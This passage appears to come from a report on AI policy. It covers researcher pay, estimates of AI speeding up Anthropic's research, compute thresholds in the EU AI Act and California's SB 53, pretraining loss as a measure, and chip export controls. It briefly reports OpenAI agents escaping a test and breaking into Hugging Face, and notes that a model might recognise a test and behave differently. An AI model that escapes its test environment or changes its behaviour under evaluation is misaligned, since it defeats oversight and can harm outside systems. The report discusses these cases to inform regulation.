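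They also suggest that knowledge can spread without people moving. Most of DeepSeek's staff had no American university degree, and a degree would not have given them access to OpenAI's methods anyway. The company must have learned mainly from published work, public models and its own experiments.

Lambert thinks many Chinese laboratories are particularly good at following others' work. A team that already knows what the finished system should do needs patient improvement of every part more than a new idea. Students often do core work at these laboratories, and Lambert thought they had fewer distractions and less interest in office politics. Some Chinese industry leaders doubted that their education system would produce the riskier research that opens new fields. Lambert called this contrast between following and opening new fields oversimplified. Company communications staff sat in on the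 meetings. The only major laboratory the group could not visit was DeepSeek, which has invented several methods of its own.

### Why a few researchers earn so much

Pay was rising long before Meta's campaign. *The New York Times* estimated DeepMind's staff costs at around $345,000 per employee in the mid-2010s, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Top pay in the field reached $500,000 by 2017, and packages for leading software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. Epoch AI's rough figures for annual pay in 2026 are around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for many researchers at leading laboratories, and more than $30 million for a few superstars.

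One person can earn a hundred times as much as another without being a hundred times as able. Epoch AI explains this with economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", which occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less able people cannot replace that person. For example, few people remember who came second to Usain Bolt in the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, although he won by only 0.12 seconds.

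Both conditions apply to AI research. One improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users at once. Hiring more people is a poor substitute for judgment because even a rich laboratory can run only so many large experiments. In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory can run ten at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them, and a superstar from three. A second very good researcher may learn only from the same two, so the laboratory will pay a lot for the superstar.

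Competition pushes pay up further, since each company hopes to win an enormous market. Some of the pay is for managing teams or for knowing about a competitor's experiments. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality, so it cannot say how much each cause contributes.

High pay for researchers favors the companies with the most compute. For example, a hundred researchers at $30 million each would cost $3 billion a year, less than 8% of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026. At a company spending a tenth as much on compute, the same team would cost 75% as much as the compute.

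The pay gap also extends to junior staff. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Ho thinks this is one reason Chinese researchers stay in the United States.

Pay has not stopped people from moving, though. By early 2026 OpenAI was offering more of its pay in shares than competitors, and it had shortened the time before new employees fully owned their stock options. These terms make a job more attractive, but they also give employees less to lose by resigning.

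The prediction that skilled people would spread across more organisations was partly right. Anthropic became a leader, and DeepSeek built a capable team from people the American companies had never employed. But high pay still draws researchers to the largest companies. Without a count of leading researchers by employer, nobody can say whether they are less concentrated than in 2023.

### When AI does the research

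AI agents could make this competition for talent less important. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as before, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality.

To find a better measure, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on model scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which included unreleased models.

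Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

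METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates AI's share at less than half after allowing for growth in R&D compute.

The estimate applies best to well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the result significant but thought it unclear how far it extends to more complex work. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove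 confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so at least one leader still considers its secrets worth protecting.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers must improve their methods for overall AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means they must improve three times as fast.

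Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple model in which labour L and experiment compute C are equally important:

rate of improvement in methods = √L × √C.

With C fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allowed for the rate to rise twofold to threefold, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's final estimate was about tenfold, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees informally reported a twelvefold gain. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people, since ten people who must coordinate get less done than one person working ten times as fast.

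If that is right, a developer can now get research labour without outcompeting rivals for staff, which should help companies that cannot afford star researchers. But agents run on chips, so using them for research would turn much of the talent advantage into a larger compute advantage. Suppose a leader and a follower have equally good human researchers, but the leader has ten times the compute for experiments. In Cotra's model, the leader's methods improve √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If agents do nearly all the research and each company devotes the same share of its compute to them, the leader also has ten times the labour, and its methods improve √10 × √10, or ten, times as fast.

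That extreme case had not happened by late 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. People still choose which experiments get scarce compute, and Epoch AI expects the best of them to earn even more as they direct larger numbers of agents. Followers can pay to use the leaders' public models or run open-weight ones, but the leaders may keep their best research models to themselves.

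Agents could also make it easier for a laboratory to keep its methods secret. An agent cannot resign and take its knowledge to a competitor, so a laboratory that needs fewer people would have fewer who could leave with its methods. But a follower with capable agents could reconstruct a method more quickly once it knew the method worked.

The public lag shows no sign yet that faster research has put the leaders out of reach. If the whole frontier had advanced twice as fast at a constant lag, the gap in ECI points should have doubled, but in September 2026 it was no wider than its earlier average. Followers may have sped up too, perhaps with the help of the leaders' own models. Anthropic is only one of the leaders, and some of its gains were in models that outsiders could not use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that newer internal models raised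 the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who followed only public releases could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

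## Rules triggered by the compute of one training run

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. These laws are based on the assumption that any model powerful enough to need oversight will also require a very large training run. This was reasonable in 2023, but by late 2026 some models that had advanced the frontier were below California's threshold. Regulators can still use thresholds to decide which developers to look at first, provided that lawmakers lower the thresholds regularly and also use other tests.

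### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator would like to identify a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Training compute helps because a developer can estimate it in advance from the number of weights and the amount of training text it has chosen. Afterwards it can count the operations from its records of how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the run takes

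20,000 × 7.8 million × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

An inspector with access to the data centre's records could check how much compute a training run used. Other measures come later, because nobody can know how many users a model will have before its release or test it for dangerous abilities before it exists.

Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as training compute grew, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. By outside estimates, OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it did to train GPT-3, and GPT-4 was far more capable. So a lawmaker in 2023 could reasonably expect the next dangerous model to need more compute than any before it.

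### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California later used the same number in its law SB 53. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Its strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

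| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Duties before release | Test the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a report on the model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments |
| Duties afterwards | Report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must review their framework every year |
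| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |

SB 53 is mainly a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying on companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies some power to check them. It counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

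California's threshold did not change in 2026, but the state began to consider broader rules. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to act on many of these proposals.

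Changing the threshold also takes legislation. California's technology department must review the law's definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. As soon as SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that nothing guaranteed the thresholds would keep pace with new training techniques.

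### A first filter, or the wrong measure

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They thought compute was the best available measure for a first filter, because it correlates with capability, is hard to hide and is known early. A developer whose training run exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine any further duties. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and argued that regulators should not use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed.

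Another advantage of this filter is that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies without naming them, because they can't afford such large runs. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency in the example above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many more companies can afford.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Small recent models were already outperforming much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model from the previous year. Training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training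 Llama took about 7 × 10^23, about a fifth as much, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale, and so saw no particular number of operations as the point where a model becomes dangerous. If governments used thresholds anyway, Hooker wanted them to change as the field developed and to be combined with other measures of risk in an index.

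The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both call for updates and additional measures, but they disagree about how much damage an error does. If a filter includes a harmless model, its developer wastes some time on paperwork and tests, whereas the regulator may not learn that a dangerous model exists if the filter misses it. Heim and Koessler's design therefore works much better with a threshold that is too low than with one that is too high, and efficiency gains eventually make every fixed threshold too high.

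### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

If methods become six times as efficient each year, the estimate from Ho and colleagues, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need

10^26 / 6^t

operations after t years. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, and it falls below 10^25 after about 15 months. Epoch AI's slower and faster estimates put the tenfold fall at 25 and 12 months.

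SB 53 became law in late September 2025. At the sixfold rate, a capability that then required 10^26 operations required only about 1.2 × 10^25, or an eighth as many, by early December 2026. A developer could then have matched the weakest model the law was written to cover while staying well below the threshold.

A single correction would soon be out of date too. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and an urgency clause to speed one up needs a two-thirds vote. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. By then, a capability that needed 10^25 operations in December 2026 would need about 1.4 × 10^24.

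### Covering too many models and missing capable ones

A fixed threshold can also become too low, because developers keep buying more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected how much compute the world would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Kumar and Manning also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

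The forecasts are not yet due. The one for 10^26 now looks more doubtful, because forecasts of this kind start from outsiders' estimates of training compute, and Anthropic has disclosed that those estimates were too high for its models.

One threshold can be too low and too high at once because compute budgets and efficiency rise together. A model can exceed the threshold through size, while a better-designed one stays below it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took around 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, well below it, yet scored about 11 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the two scores come from different editions. In early 2025, a European official who relied on compute alone would have examined Llama 3.1 405B but not R1.

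Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, however many better models exist. For dangers like this, the threshold should fall as methods improve. But if officials mainly want to examine the newest abilities, which nobody yet understands, they can stop examining last year's models and raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Because these purposes require moving the threshold in opposite directions, a single threshold cannot serve both for long.

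### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed information about how it trains its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, thought public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

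McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew out the consequences for policy the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his argument:

- Training compute is a poorer guide to the pace of progress at the frontier than most people expected.
- Progress may speed up even if training runs do not grow much, because AI is doing more of the research on algorithms.
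- Rules should also take account of what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research.
- A threshold of 10^26 on its own may miss capable models.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. He acknowledged that disclosing the figures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep them secret.

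Anthropic's disclosure is more credible because it invites more regulation of the company. If Anthropic had wanted to escape SB 53's duties for a particular model, it would have done better to say nothing. However, it does benefit from a reputation for efficiency, and outsiders cannot check its compute count.

McCandlish cited an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. Another obstacle may have been that lawmakers had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If the break-in did not meet that requirement either, a lower compute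 threshold would not have been enough to make OpenAI report it.

### Which models were below the threshold

Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so outsiders had to guess. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the company had confirmed its count included reinforcement learning and other post-training. This rules out the easiest explanation, that the models had passed 10^26 in a stage Anthropic left out.

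Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5, had probably used more than 10^26 operations, while Opus models up to version 4.8 had probably used less. Nesov had earlier estimated that pretraining the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, but cut the estimate to about a quarter of that after the disclosure.

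If Nesov is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company. One model above the threshold of 10^26 operations makes its owner a frontier developer, and Anthropic easily passes the revenue test. It must publish a safety framework but does not have to publish a report before releasing a model below the threshold.

McCandlish's statement also covers only released models. The curve Kaplan published ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available Claude model. Anthropic did not say how much compute it used to train any of the three. Compute thresholds have an advantage for such models because they can apply during training, long before a rule that depends on release.

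Chips perform more operations a second at lower precision, when the numbers they work with are shorter. According to Nesov, older chips are usually twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. Two developers could therefore use the same Rubin chips for the same time, and the one working at 8-bit precision could report more than four times as many operations. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations alike and makes no adjustment for precision.

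### What it means for verification

The disclosure matters for international agreements as well as for domestic law. Many proposals to slow AI development would have inspectors watch every large data centre, on the assumption that nobody could train a dangerous model anywhere else. backslashN gave the example of Plan A, under which countries would share improvements in algorithms openly. Its designers considered this safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit the improvements. If frontier models need less compute than the designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train them. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

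Nesov was less worried, arguing that what matters is the compute needed for the most dangerous abilities. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient. A secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it. That would take about 29,000 of the chips in the earlier example running for 100 days, which is hard to hide.

This reassurance may not last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after 15 months, and 2,900 chips could then do the same job. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters each year or slow the spread of better methods. Slowing that spread would be the reverse of what Plan A proposes.

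### Reasoning training, distillation and tools

More than a year before the disclosure, Venkat Somala, Anson Ho and Séb Krier, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explained in *Three Challenges Facing Compute-Based AI Policies* (2025) that compute was becoming a weaker guide because developers were changing how they made and used models. Figures for DeepSeek's models show how large the effects of these changes can be.

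Reasoning training can add a lot of capability with little extra compute. Training DeepSeek's V3 into R1 increased total compute by only 18% but raised the ECI score from about 132 to 139. A compute threshold set using base models would not have accounted for such a jump.

The compute count for a distilled model leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities, because it doesn't include the teacher model's training. Alibaba pretrained its 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on answers from DeepSeek's R1 added less than 10^21 FLOP, about 0.02 per cent of the pretraining compute, and made it nearly as good as R1 at competition mathematics. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.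 The fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of that threshold.

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it work on each problem for longer or giving it software tools. These methods use compute when people run the model, and training thresholds don't include that compute. A model that is harmless as a simple chatbot may be dangerous as an agent with a web browser, a programming environment and several days to work.

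Regulators can fix some of this by counting more of the compute used in training. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, so R1's extra training would count. But nobody has a good rule for dividing a teacher model's compute among the models trained on its outputs, especially when the teacher belongs to a competitor.

### Lower thresholds and moving ones

Anthropic's proposal is the simplest fix. A threshold of 10^25 would match the European one and probably cover many models that SB 53 now misses, though not a model like R1. At the sixfold rate, the law would then take about 15 months to become as out of date as it is now.

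A lower threshold has the drawback of covering more models. California's revenue test exempts small companies from the strictest duties, so lawmakers could lower the threshold without burdening them much. But the test can also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model and has almost no revenue because it has nothing to sell.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number steady enough for regulators to plan for. With Grok 4's run as the largest, the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

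That is half of California's current threshold, but it would rise whenever a training run set a new compute record. One developer's wasteful run could raise the threshold enough to exempt more efficient competitors from oversight. A relative threshold therefore suits officials who want to examine the biggest new models, but works badly against dangers that arise at a fixed level.

### Pretraining loss as a measure

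OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure on 22 November 2026. Pretraining loss shows how well a base model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that really comes next at position i, the loss over N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If it gave the right token a probability of four-fifths, the loss would be 0.22, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

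Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. A limit on loss would not go out of date in the way that the 10^26 compute threshold has, because loss falls when a better algorithm or better data improves a base model, even if the training compute stays the same.

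Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve in reply, but described three drawbacks of loss as a limit. The most serious is that it cannot register anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists some of Kaplan's figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
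|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a far lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

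The second drawback is that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. A legal limit would need a common test text that no developer had trained on. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

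Loss therefore measures the results of pretraining better than compute does, but it is no better than compute for measuring what comes afterwards. Loss would have been much more useful in 2023, when most of a model's ability came from pretraining.

### Testing models and regulating companies

Kaplan proposed using several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic offered to share such data with OpenAI and other developers. These measures are much closer than training compute to what regulators worry about, and they would reflect gains from distillation or reasoning training.

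But capability tests have weaknesses that compute does not. They need a trained model, so they cannot reveal a risk before training starts. Results depend on the testers' effort and tools, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try hard. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Independent testing during training, which California's November recommendations include, would deal with some of these problems, but someone must first decide which of the thousands of existing models to test. Compute is still an easy way to make an initial list, as long as officials can add models that score well on public benchmarks.

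Lawmakers could also attach duties to companies instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes basing these duties on a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. The same duties would then apply to a company's large models, its small, efficient ones, and those it used only internally. SB 53 already partly takes this approach, because its safety frameworks and revenue test apply to developers.

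A single training run can be a poor measure of a company's scale. The $140 million cost of a run of 10^26 operations is less than 0.4% of what Anthropic was spending on compute each year in late 2026. A rule based on spending or total compute would cover such a company however efficient its final training runs became. It would still miss a small follower that copied the result cheaply, so regulators would need to test the follower's model itself.

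## Oversight through control of chips and data centres

Rules based on the number of operations in one training run can miss capable models, so some researchers would rather control the hardware. Governments could decide who may buy AI chips, limit how much compute a company uses for research, or agree with other countries on how much anyone may use. All these ideas depend on a few companies and countries holding most of the compute. They still hold most of the compute needed to build the newest models, but reproducing a given capability takes less compute every year. On the evidence so far, controls on compute can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it.

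### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this kind of oversight. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and while one person is using its computing power nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can detect, withhold and count large amounts of compute, and that only a few companies can make the chips. Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards safer uses and enforce rules.

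They also explained that rules about the use of AI would not be enough, because running one copy of a model takes so little compute that nobody could find every copy once the weights are public or stolen.

Detection works only if powerful models need large sites. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. The leaders still depend on very large sites, such as the one in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which at the same rate would draw about 2.6 megawatts. An official who looked only for the largest sites might therefore overlook a capable follower.

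A government can withhold compute only if the compute has few owners and they know who their users are. Ownership has become more concentrated since 2024, and five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Control over who uses the compute has been weaker. Until the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, Chinese developers could rent American chips in other countries' data centres. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

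Counting chips depends least on concentration, because every chip has a known speed, though a register of chips is easier to keep when there are few sellers and owners. Officials can still count chips as well as they could in 2024, but the count is now a poorer guide to what a developer can build because AI methods are improving so quickly.

The manufacture of advanced AI chips still depends on very few companies. Sastry and colleagues reported that Taiwan's TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply, and that Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres. Nvidia has since lost some market share, but its main competitors also rely on TSMC. A government with influence over TSMC and ASML can therefore still affect almost every leading developer. Chinese developers are the main exception, because Huawei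 became China's largest source of AI compute in 2025.

Controls work best when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive and when the work has to happen in a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues expected controls to weaken over time because better algorithms, cheaper chips and training spread over many sites were slowly undermining all three conditions. They were right about algorithms, which may have improved faster than they expected. Training over the internet has been a smaller problem so far, because even the largest such runs use very little compute by frontier standards.

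Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever that happens to be, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Controls on large clusters can keep working for frontier policies, but officials who want to contain a fixed capability have to watch ever smaller computers. Toner thinks a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

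### What export controls did to Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes two camps in the debate. Anthropic and many China hawks want to use the American lead in compute while it lasts, and say that delay would give China the advantage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that stricter controls would speed up China's own chip industry and end its dependence on American technology.

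Supporters and critics of export controls were both partly right about compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen, as supporters expected. Huawei's rise supports the critics, since export controls had interrupted Nvidia's sales, but Chinese chips had not made up for the missing imports.

The figures leave out restricted chips that reached China anyway. Nanos and colleagues estimate these at 1.5 gigawatts, enough to run about 1.2 million H100s at about 1.3 kilowatts each. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the total Chinese-owned stock at the end of 2025, although some of the chips may have arrived later. Adding them to that stock would give China about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what Google owned.

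The controls did not produce a growing American lead in capability. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in December 2026. These figures use different scales, so they cannot prove that the gap halved, but they are evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips would make Chinese developers fall further behind.

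The controls may still have had an effect, since Chinese developers might have caught up completely if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted. The controls also had large gaps, so their record is weak evidence of what strict controls would achieve.

The US Commerce Department closed some of the gaps in mid-November 2026. According to Rhodium Group, its new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, requires licences for sales to five countries from which chips often reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies:

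| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls on renting, smuggling and chip sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group expects the real policy to fall somewhere between the two. It also estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. In the earlier formula for a follower's lag, t = ln R / ln(g × h), doubling the leader's advantage R adds

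ln 2 / ln(6 × 3) ≈ 0.24 years,

or about three months, if methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's compute triples. If the follower's compute does not grow at all, the extra lag is between four and five months. Even the difference between the lowest and highest ratios for 2030, 3 and 17, is worth only about seven months. This is a rough guide, because Rhodium Group compares countries and the formula compares developers. It does suggest that a very large change in chip supply would have a modest effect on the lag.

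Recent forecasts are consistent with a delay of this size. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be a clear setback for Moonshot, but it is within the four to 14 months that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises a CNBC report that said the gap could widen through 2027. It is too early to check either forecast.

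If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much is due to chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers are also making it harder for Chinese companies to use their models, which would limit distillation. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the controls to hurt China in the short term and give it more reason to develop its own chips. Chinese analysts told Tao much the same. Supporters of export controls may therefore be right about the short term, and critics about the long term.

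### Limits on a company's research compute

Export controls restrict followers, but other proposals would slow the leaders by limiting the compute they use to improve their models. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how soon more capable AI arrives.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, responded with several options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Under one, the law would require a company to use perhaps 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with few exceptions, so it would gain little by disguising commercially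 valuable work as safety research, and auditors would not have to judge which projects qualified. Another option would let companies use an AI model for research only once some months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a more concrete plan:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the user and other details.
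2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. It sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. People and AI systems share this work.
4. It publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.
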